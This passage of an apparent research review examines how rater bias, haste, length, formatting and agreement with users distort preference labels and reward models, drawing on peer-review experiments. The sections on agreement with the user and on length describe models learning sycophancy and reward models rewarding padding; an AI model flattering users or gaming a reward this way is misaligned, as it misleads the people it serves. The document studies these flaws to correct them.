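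Allowing for institutes' success rates reduced the racial gap by only 14% in this analysis. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) found in *NIH peer review* that the scores for individual criteria fully account for the racial gap in overall scores, but this finding doesn't explain why the criterion scores differ. For *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, the NIH had reviewers assess matched applications from 400 Black and 400 white scientists, with and without identifying details. Boudreau reports that white applicants scored higher when reviewers could see who they were, and that hiding applicants' identities narrowed the gap mainly by lowering white applicants' scores. But the effect of blinding did not differ significantly between the two groups.

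AI developers could misread their own data in the same way. If medical answers get lower grades than travel advice, the raters may be biased against medical answers, or the model may be worse at medicine.

### Novel ideas and distant reviewers

In a randomised study published in 2016, Boudreau and colleagues tested how a reviewer's field affects their scores. A research university was awarding small grants for early ideas about endocrine disease. The organisers randomly assigned each proposal to many medical researchers instead of choosing the closest experts. They measured the distance between reviewer and proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals.

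The closest reviewers scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.5. The researchers think this is because people who know a field notice more of a proposal's flaws. Using only the closest experts would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking, which could change decisions considerably.

Distance still explains little of the disagreement between reviewers. Scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Even if half the reviewers had been as close as possible and half as distant as possible, the 0.86-point difference between them would account for only about 6% of the variance. With reviewers spread more evenly, it would account for around 2%.

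The same study measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with a little novelty and fell sharply for the most novel proposals. This pattern was the same for close experts and outsiders. Researchers can't randomly assign novelty without changing a proposal's content, so the most novel proposals may also have been weaker in other ways.

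Evidence from journals is less discouraging for novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of 49 journals, found no strong link between a manuscript's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. Finished papers come with results, which may make an unusual idea less risky to support than in a grant proposal.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested reactions to risk more directly. They had 605 experienced grant reviewers score short summaries of imaginary proposals, some with weaknesses in the method or the applicant's record. Weaknesses predicted scores more strongly than strengths did, and similarity to the reviewer's own research did not help predict them. But the summaries differed mainly in their weaknesses, which gave strengths little chance to affect scores.

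### When raters know or guess who wrote an answer

Rating software normally identifies answers only as A and B. When a developer collects preference labels for training, both answers often come from the same model, so a rater who admires or dislikes that model has no reason to favour either one. The source matters more when a company compares its model with a rival's, or a model's answer with a person's.

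Labels can change people's opinions of a text. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found that people thought more highly of a text when they knew a human expert had written it. Knowing that AI was involved did not lower their opinion. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Tiffany Zhu and colleagues report that people who could not tell human and AI texts apart without labels strongly preferred the texts labelled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Both studies contrasted humans with AI, so two companies' names on similar chatbot answers might have a smaller effect, or none.

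Hiding the label may not be enough, because models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained software to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97% of the time. People are probably much worse at this, but a rater who has read thousands of answers from one model may learn the phrases it uses most. Some answers also give the model's name. Developers could ask raters to guess the source after each choice, as some of the blinding trials did, and check whether raters favour one company more often when they guess correctly.

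### Raters outside their competence

In 2024, Google's contractor GlobalLogic changed its instructions for some people rating answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, quotes both versions. GlobalLogic had previously told raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in areas such as coding or mathematics. It then told them not to skip specialist prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge.

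Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work. Someone who knows no chemistry can tell whether an explanation is clear. The notes would let Google exclude or discount these ratings when accuracy matters, though Android Authority doesn't report whether it does. If the ratings are combined into a single overall score, a high rating for clarity could hide a chemical error.

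Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that raters working outside their field would miss more flaws, which would favor the answers that contain them. Suppose one of two answers is better presented but contains a serious error, which a specialist notices 80% of the time and a non-specialist 20%. If raters who notice the error pick the other answer and the rest go by presentation, the specialist picks the flawed answer 20% of the time and the non-specialist 80%.

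| Who decides | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 80% |
| Three specialists by majority | 90% |
| One non-specialist | 20% |
| Three non-specialists by majority | 10% |

Extra votes make the specialists more accurate and the non-specialists less accurate, although agreement within each group would be about the same. The percentages are invented, and the reporting on Gemini doesn't show how often its raters missed errors. The example also assumes the worst case, in which the wrong answer is better presented.

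A rater's taste in topics matters less when they compare two answers, because both respond to the same prompt, but it could still affect rubric grades. Novelty could matter in either format, because a rater who doesn't know the subject may mistake an unusual but correct approach for an error.

### Do haste and load make these biases worse?

The trials described above show that names can sway reviewers and that distance from a subject affects scores. None of them compared hurried judges with unhurried ones or randomly gave some a heavier load, so they don't show whether either effect grows when people are short of time.

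Shah notes that some researchers defend showing authors' names partly because names help reviewers decide where to spend their limited time. A reviewer who uses names this way may check an unknown author's proof line by line but trust a famous author's, and would presumably do so more often when busy.

The review *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which Harris and colleagues encouraged quick judgements by telling English clinicians that they were taking a speed-reading survey. The clinicians saw the same abstracts attributed to either a rich or a poor country. When attributed to a rich country, the abstracts scored 1.35 points higher out of 100 for strength of evidence, a difference that could be chance, and 4.5 points higher for relevance. Everyone got the speed-reading instruction, so the experiment can't show whether people reading slowly would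 have been less biased.

Comparing different trials doesn't settle the question either. Names had a much larger effect in Huber and colleagues' experiment, where reviewers read one full paper, than in Pleskac and colleagues' study, where they rated about 31 abstracts. If load were the main cause, we would expect the opposite. But the Nobel laureate's name in Huber's experiment is a far stronger signal than a coauthor's academic rank in Pleskac's study.

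A direct test would need four groups, with names shown or hidden and time short or ample. The quantity to estimate is a difference between two differences:

extra bias from haste = (score with name − score without name, short time) − (score with name − score without name, ample time)

If haste increased the effect of an author's name on reviewers by half, detecting that increase would take about 16 times as many reviews as detecting the original effect. Few journals could recruit that many reviewers. Companies that buy preference labels by the hundred thousand could run the equivalent test on raters, varying the time limit and whether each rater knows the subject.

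## Do length, polish and other people's opinions sway them?

Padding a peer review with empty text raised its rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. People who compare AI answers also tend to pick the longer and more neatly formatted one, but often because it contains more information. When researchers showed people an answer beside a padded version of it, people chose the padded version only a third of the time. Other people's opinions seem to sway judges most when they hear them before forming their own.

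### Padded reviews at NeurIPS

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference and made a padded version of each by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the text of multiple-choice questions. The padding raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything to the assessment. Then 458 people who had reviewed other papers for the conference each rated one review of a paper close to their own field, with the original or padded version assigned at random.

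The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A padded review's rating was higher than a rating of its original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, that is a gap of half a standard deviation. For comparison, in Pleskac and colleagues' study of blinding, each step up in the coauthors' academic rank was associated with ratings 0.19 standard deviations higher.

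The evaluators also rated each review on four criteria, using five-point scales. Padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding of the paper by 0.25. The longer reviews may have looked more thorough, and that impression seems to have raised the other scores too, since a copied abstract doesn't make a reviewer's claims any better supported.

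The evaluators were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would for a real decision. Still, the result suggests that length could partly explain the *BMJ* finding that reviews improve with up to three hours' work, since reviewers who spent longer probably also wrote more. In a later abstract, Goldberg and colleagues warn that the same bias can distort tests of how well language models write reviews.

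### How length can be a fair sign of quality

An answer that covers three possible causes of a headache will be longer than one that covers a single cause, and it may be the better answer. A rater who picks the longer answer is therefore not necessarily biased. Researchers have tried to separate length from quality with statistics and experiments.

The statistical method adds length to the Bradley–Terry formula:

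P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B) + g × (length of A − length of B))))

Here s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, and g measures how much extra length helps. The same two models are compared on many questions, and the gap in length varies between questions, so we can estimate g separately from s. But a model's longer answers may also contain more useful content. In that case g includes some real quality, and correcting for length removes that quality too.

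Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment that changed the length and kept the content the same. Such an experiment measures only the effect of padding, though, and most long answers contain more than that.

### Longer answers in preference data

As early as 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that controlling for length reduced people's measured preference for summaries by the team's model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues showing that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in training datasets.

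By 2024 the issue had reached Chatbot Arena, a public ranking website where users voted between two anonymous models' answers. Some results looked odd, such as the high rank of the small model GPT-4o-mini. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, corrected the rankings for length and formatting, and the order changed. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tied for first place on hard questions.

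Scale AI, which also sells training data, reported a strong link between answer length and users' votes in its own chat application (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Correcting for length moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of deeper thinking.

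Around 60% of these users made three or fewer comparisons, so the preference for length doesn't depend on having judged hundreds of answers. They were using the chatbot for their own purposes, and some may have wanted more detail.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found signs that raters favour longer answers both because they want detail and because length gives a misleading impression. It reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same question, and after allowing for which model wrote each one, a one standard deviation increase in length went with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100. The same increase in relevance to the question went with a rating 3.69 points higher.

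The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, so more detail was probably often welcome. In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, compared with 7% who asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, so the preference for length was partly a matter of taste. But longer answers also seemed more factual to people, while the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed.

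### When people see the padding

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model lengthen answers to 100 questions without changing anything else, then shorten the results, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three online workers compared each pair. In the 89 pairs with a majority verdict, the longer answer won 33.7% of the time. With so few pairs, the true figure could be from about 24% to 44%, still below half. Reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs.

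This is the opposite of what happened at NeurIPS. One likely reason is that the workers saw both versions together, which made the empty words obvious, whereas each person at NeurIPS saw only one. If so, padding would work better on rubric grades, which raters often give to one answer at a time, than on comparisons. But the two experiments also used different kinds of text and different ways of padding it.

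Working conditions may matter too. Bharadwaj and colleagues limited each worker to three comparisons per study, required a written reason for every choice, and expected a task to take three to four minutes. Workers had no time to tire of the task and couldn't just click on an answer, so the results are a useful baseline for fresh raters. Someone on their two-hundredth pair might choose differently.

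### Formatting and confident tone

People like formatting more consistently than length. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven preference datasets. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, even with length held constant. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to be more structured, people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, which was 89.5% of the time.

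A list can make an answer easier to use, so preferring lists may be reasonable. That preference could still mislead a rater if the better-formatted answer is wrong.

Ordinary preference data can be misleading about whether people like jargon. In a sample of training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people chose the version with added jargon only 20.9% of the time. Technical answers in ordinary data probably have other merits, such as more expertise, and a reward model can learn to score jargon highly because it appears alongside them.

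The effect of a confident tone is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which people overestimated how factual assertive answers were. This is more worrying than a liking for lists because tone can hide errors. But Movva and colleagues found no general taste for confidence. A definitive, unqualified answer raised the win rate by 8 points on Reddit, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points in PRISM. They had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show whether a confident tone helps wrong answers win.

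### Agreement with the user

Several early studies found that people prefer answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the best known of these, in which Sharma and colleagues found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. This preference could teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, though agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic.

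Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate the two. They used a language model to assess whether each user's claim was valid and to score how much each answer agreed with the claim, from a strong challenge to explicit approval. On a validation set, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority human judgement about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

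| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early dataset) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 14.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 14.2 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 4.1 points | −2.3 points |

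When one answer agreed with the user more than the other did, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with valid claims. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where users strongly favoured answers that supported their mistaken views on moral or personal matters. Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study their values, showed no such pattern. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of participants may explain the difference.

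Peer review has a close equivalent. Besides running the padding trial, Goldberg and colleagues asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They matched 418 pairs of reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, that were similar in length and in the ratings other people gave them. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher, more than twice the effect of padding. People who had not written the paper showed no strong preference for favourable reviews.

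Some authors may have had good reason to dislike a negative review, since they know their own paper best. But if the pattern carries over to AI, raters who judge replies to their own questions would be easier to flatter than raters who judge a stranger's conversation.

### Correcting for length

Developers can correct a reward model by training it on examples in which the longer answer is worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers that people had already rejected and added them to the training data, still marked as rejected. Together with similar examples for jargon and vagueness, these cut the share of padded answers that reward models scored higher from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the 33.7% that people preferred. Scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

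Correcting for length can also remove preferences that developers should keep. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites tests of two other methods. Both made reward models less dependent on length but also worse at predicting people's choices. On questions where people favoured the longer answer, failures more than doubled.

*BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test built from real Arena votes where people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. A reward model that favours long answers should do badly on it, but one that always favoured short answers would do well, so developers also need to test cases where the longer answer was better.

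### Hearing someone else's verdict

A previous verdict can sway reviewers who learn of it before they read. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 peer-review process* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a trial in which 134 junior reviewers each assessed one of 19 machine learning papers. Some first learned that their paper was a resubmission, which implied that another conference had rejected it. They scored it almost one point lower on a ten-point scale than the other reviewers did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). A rater who sees that a colleague has marked an answer as poor may similarly start looking for faults.

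Seeing other people's scores can also lead reviewers to change their own. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran experiments in two grant competitions with 369 reviewers. After scoring a proposal, each reviewer saw invented scores attributed to colleagues and could revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues report in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* that 47% of reviewers changed their scores in one experiment of this kind.

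Changing a score after seeing a colleague's can be reasonable. If the colleague is as reliable as you are, the best estimate is halfway between the two scores. The asymmetry that Lane and colleagues found is harder to defend, because it would make panels more cautious even when the more favorable score was right.

Influence between raters also makes averaging less useful. Suppose the second of two equally reliable raters moves halfway towards the first one's score, and the developer then averages the two. The first rater's opinion now counts for three quarters of the result. If a single rater's errors have variance E, the average has an error variance of:

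(3/4)² × E + (1/4)² × E = 0.625 E

Two independent raters would have reduced it to 0.5 E. The developer paid for two opinions but got the equivalent of 1.6 independent ones, even though the recorded scores agree more closely than before.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers stick to their first scores, a form of anchoring. They asked 108 computer science researchers to review a made-up paper. One group first saw a frozen chart in which the paper's method barely worked. After these reviewers submitted their scores, Liu's team blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart with much better results, and let them revise. The other group saw the working chart from the start.

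The revised scores were almost the same as the other group's, so there was no sign of anchoring. But the trial was small, and a bias that left reviewers halfway between their first score and the right one could have gone unnoticed. The reviewers also had an easy excuse for changing their minds, because the fault was in the chart and not in their reading. At a real conference, NeurIPS 2016, reviewers changed the scores in only 9.8% of reviews after the authors replied, though many replies may have contained no new evidence.

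This is mildly encouraging for AI developers. A rater who gives a verdict and then sees a reliable fact-check may revise the verdict properly, especially if the software doesn't present the revision as correcting a mistake.

The largest trial tested for herding, the tendency of a group to follow whoever speaks first. Stelmakh and colleagues divided about 1,500 papers at ICML, another machine learning conference, into two groups. They asked each paper's most positive reviewer to open the discussion in one group and its most negative reviewer to open it in the other. The acceptance rates did not differ significantly. All the reviewers had already submitted their reviews, which may have protected them from herding. Raters who record a verdict before they talk to colleagues might be similarly protected, but the trial provides little evidence about raters who see someone else's choice first.

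### Does haste make these cues stronger?

The closest available test concerns advice from an AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved problems with an AI's recommendation, which some saw before forming an answer and others saw afterwards. The paper reports that time pressure made people who saw the advice first significantly more likely to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Seeing the advice first also saved time, so a hurried rater has a reason to want to see it first.

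An AI's recommendation is a much more direct cue than length or formatting, and people may treat it differently. But in the experiment, hurried people relied more on something other than their own reading. Raters who see an AI's verdict first will probably follow its mistakes more often when they have less time.

Length may sway raters as a cue or because longer texts take more time to read, and these effects are easy to confuse. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which people were best at spotting a language model's faulty reasoning when its explanation was of medium length. A short explanation may give readers too little to check, and a long one may tire them. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) recommends limiting or recording reading time to separate the effects of cue and time.

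*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that raters who are tired or don't care may fall back on the rule that longer is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue more generally that stressful conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, creating a shared bias. These are both hypotheses, and outsiders can't easily test them because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, the available preference datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks and time on task.

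Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded pairs would suit such a test because fresh raters choose the padded answer only about a third of the time. In the simple speed-accuracy model described earlier, cutting the time from ten minutes to three raised the share of raters misled by a surface cue from 25% to 44%. Detecting a difference that large would take only about 95 independent judgements at each time limit.

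## How far could hurried labels distort a trained model?

Hurried labels could seriously distort a trained model if many raters take the same shortcut, but much less if haste only makes them commit random errors. Experiments with deliberately damaged labels support this distinction. They can't show how much haste has distorted any real model, because nobody has published how often hurried raters make mistakes or in which direction.

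### Random slips

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. Haste then reverses a share e of the labels at random, perhaps because raters misread a sentence or click the wrong button. The share of labels that favour A becomes:

recorded preference = e + (1 − 2e) × 0.70

A stays ahead as long as e is below 0.5, but its lead shrinks. Running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards gives the gap in scores that a reward model would infer from a recorded preference p:

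reward difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Labels reversed at random | Recorded preference for A | Reward difference | Labels needed, compared with no slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 25 times |

The last column is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² because slips multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e, while the sampling error in the recorded share falls only with the square root of the number of labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a result of the same form for direct preference optimization. With n labels and d adjustable parameters, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e). The proof covers a simplified model and a corrected training method that requires the value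 of e, which a developer would have to estimate.

Random slips also shrink large reward differences proportionally more than small ones. When e is 20%, a 95% preference falls to 77%, which removes 59% of the reward difference. For a 70% preference, the loss is 42%. The reward model still ranks the two answers correctly but understates the difference between them.

### A shared shortcut

Now suppose that A is short and correct, and B is long and wrong. Careful raters still prefer A 70% of the time, but hurried raters go partly by length and prefer it only 35% of the time. If hurried raters produce a share q of the labels:

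recorded preference = 0.70 − 0.35q

When q is 0.3, the recorded preference is 59.5% and the reward difference is 0.38. When q is above 0.57, most labels favour the wrong answer. At 0.8, only 42% of labels favour A, and the reward difference is −0.32. A majority in a sample of ten labels might favour A by chance, but this would almost certainly not happen in a sample of a thousand.

On this pair alone, a developer couldn't tell a 30% share of hurried labels from random slips in 26% of labels, because both give a recorded preference of 59.5% for A. The two differ on pairs where the correct answer is also the longer one, because random slips still lower the recorded preference for it, while hurried raters raise it. If length counts as much in favour of the correct answer there as it counted against A, and haste doesn't otherwise weaken the raters' judgement, hurried raters would choose that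 answer 91% of the time. The recorded preference for it would then be 76% when q is 0.3.

If the correct answer is the longer one in half the pairs, 68% of all labels favour the correct answer, compared with 70% without haste. A quality check would probably miss a drop that small. But a reward model trained on these labels would give an answer about 0.78 points for being correct and 0.39 for being longer. With careful raters, it would give 0.85 for being correct and nothing for length.

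A model in training can also write longer answers than any the raters saw. If the reward keeps rising with length at the same rate, a long wrong answer will outscore a short correct one once the gap in length is about twice the gap in the training pairs. A shared shortcut could therefore distort training even when q is well below 0.57.

### Many raters, few independent opinions

Raters who make the same mistakes are also worth less when a developer averages their verdicts. If n raters judge one pair and their errors have a correlation of c, they are worth this many independent raters:

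effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, three raters count as 1.9 independent raters. The effective number never exceeds 1/c, where c is the correlation, so when c is 0.1, even a thousand raters count as fewer than ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a milder example, in which 1,000 raters belong to five groups of 200 and errors correlate only within a group. Each group counts as 9.6 raters, for a total of about 48.

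Correlated errors make the average less precise, but they don't change how far it shifts in the previous example. If hurried raters prefer A 35% of the time, their labels lower the average by the same amount whether or not they tend to make their errors on the same pairs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that nobody has directly measured this correlation, c, among raters who produce preference labels. The NeurIPS reviewers of 2014 offer a rough comparison. Scores within a committee implied a reliability of 0.46 for one reviewer, but the correlation between committees implied only about 0.3. If shared errors within committees explain the gap, c was between 0.2 and 0.3. Those reviewers could discuss the papers, which raters working alone cannot do, but raters often share instructions, a timer and a vendor, which could lead them to make some of the same mistakes.

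### An estimate from measured inputs

The examples need three inputs: how often raters make random errors, how many labels come from hurried raters, and how much haste shifts their preferences.

Researchers can estimate random error by asking people to judge the same pair twice. If a rater errs with probability e each time, the two choices match with probability (1 − e)² + e². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, which implies an e of 0.20. With so few comparisons, the result is consistent with any e from about 0.12 to 0.31.

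Agreement between different people gives similar figures. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies an e of 0.16. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which implies 0.25. It also found that 50 new participants matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which implies 0.33. For comparison, journal reviewers' 61% agreement on which of two manuscripts is better implies 0.27. All of these estimates count differences of opinion as errors, so they probably overstate how often people make mistakes.

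Comparisons with a reference answer give a wider range. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites error rates of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one set of questions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), software flagged 1.4% of labels as suspect in one dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a third. A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, because the software may be unable to predict a matter of taste.

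The best available source on the share of hurried labels is the union survey of data workers. In it, 69% of workers had to meet estimated times, and at least 35% also found that those times were often too short. These are shares of workers, not labels, and the sample wasn't representative.

Nobody has measured how much haste changes raters' preferences. The NeurIPS padding trial can serve as a stand-in, since people rated a padded review above its original 64% of the time, when 50% would have meant no bias. If hurried raters prefer longer answers that often and careful raters have no length preference, haste makes raters 14 percentage points less likely to choose a short correct answer over a padded version of it.

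| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error (e) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | Measured on raters, but includes honest disagreement and error that haste did not cause |
| Share of labels from hurried raters (q) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.69 | Low value assumed; the others inferred from workers' survey answers |
| Points lost by a short correct answer when raters hurry | 0 | 14 | 35 | Middle value measured on people judging padded reviews and applied to raters by assumption; the others assumed |

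With these values, random error multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.7 to 15, with a middle value of 2.8. Haste would account for only part of that increase, since raters with plenty of time also make mistakes.

With the low values, the shared shortcut would leave a 70% preference for the short correct answer unchanged. The middle values would lower it to 65%, and the high values would lower it to 46%, reversing the verdict. The reward differences would be 0.85, 0.62 and −0.17, respectively. The middle result assumes that raters behave like the reviewers in one trial.

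Even so, the estimate suggests that haste would mostly distort labels for near ties. With the middle values, haste shifts preferences by about 5 points, enough to reverse a preference of 54% but not one of 70%. The labels would probably still reflect clear differences in quality.

The largest uncertainty is how far haste moves a preference, which the test described earlier, with padded answers and different time limits, would measure.

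### How well reward models tolerate random error

Researchers have repeatedly trained reward models on data in which they had deliberately reversed some of the labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) did this with four public datasets and four language models of different sizes. Accuracy changed little until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept more than 90%.

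At the lower end of that range, a reward model could do only slightly better than guessing. If its best accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of that leaves about 55%, while guessing gives 50%.

Accuracy also doesn't show all of the damage, because it measures only whether the better answer scored higher, not by how much. Shen and colleagues found that the reward models' predicted preferences moved towards 50% as errors increased, as the formula for random slips implies. Wu found that reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one. In the example with a 70% preference, the gap halves when 24% of labels are wrong, which is between those two figures.

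Other experiments found similar results. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Random labels do less harm than reversed ones because they are sometimes correct by chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a reward model improved with size in nearly the same way when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though it may need more comparisons to do so.

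Gao and colleagues trained a language model directly on the labels and measured how often its answers beat those of the version before this training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This fits the formula, in which going from 10% to 20% error removes a quarter of the remaining signal, and going from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

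In the simulations, the kind of error also made little difference. But all three kinds were unbiased, so this finding doesn't extend to raters who take the same shortcut.

Wrong labels may do more harm when a model is trained on them directly than when they are used to train a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as the share of reversed labels rose, and that standard direct preference optimization was among the methods most affected.

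Random errors in the labels may also bias the reward model. As Wu reversed more labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. This may be because a reward model relies more on easy features when the labels contain less information about quality. The result comes from a single dataset that already favoured length, but if it holds elsewhere, random errors are more harmful than the formula suggests.

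### Errors that lean one way

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares random and shared errors most directly. The researchers reversed some labels in HH-RLHF, either at random or according to the answers' lengths, then trained a model on the data with several methods. Dr. DPO, a version of direct preference optimization designed to withstand wrong labels, became less accurate than the ordinary version when the reversals depended on length and affected 20% of labels or more. The researchers' own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would flip after a small change to the model, lost accuracy more gradually.

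The reversed labels taught the model that shorter is better, the opposite of what hurried raters are likely to teach. The result still suggests that a method meant to protect training from wrong labels can fail when the errors are biased in one direction.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) studied a system that learns to combine the scores of several AI judges. It found that consistent over- or underrating did more harm than random variation. The figures it highlights overstate the difference because they compare random variation in 30% of ratings with consistent bias in 50%.

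The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs they fall on. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the answers' scores were closest, the reward signal almost disappeared. Reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because hurried raters are most likely to make mistakes on near ties. However, a rater who guesses gets about half of the near ties right, while Wu reversed every one of them, which is closer to a shared bias than to guessing.

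These experiments used artificial errors. The best evidence that real raters' inconsistency skews labels in one direction is still the study by Ghafouri and colleagues. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Those raters were more lenient, so leaving them in made prompts look safer. A rater counted as inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which happened in 36% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

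The scale may explain part of that pattern. Strict raters who give nearly everything a harm score between 90 and 100 will look consistent, because their scores for two prompts can rarely differ by 15 points. Raters who use the middle of the scale have more room to vary. Removing inconsistent raters would therefore raise the average harm score even if everyone's errors were random.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not vary how long raters had, so their result isn't evidence about haste. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Raters' backgrounds and personalities hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer would struggle to screen them out in advance.

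Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that raters under sustained stress will prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference should grow as raters see more distressing material. Models trained on these raters' labels should show the same bias mainly in replies to people in distress, and much less on factual questions.

Nobody has tested how far hurried labels could distort a trained model. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

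### How training can enlarge a small bias

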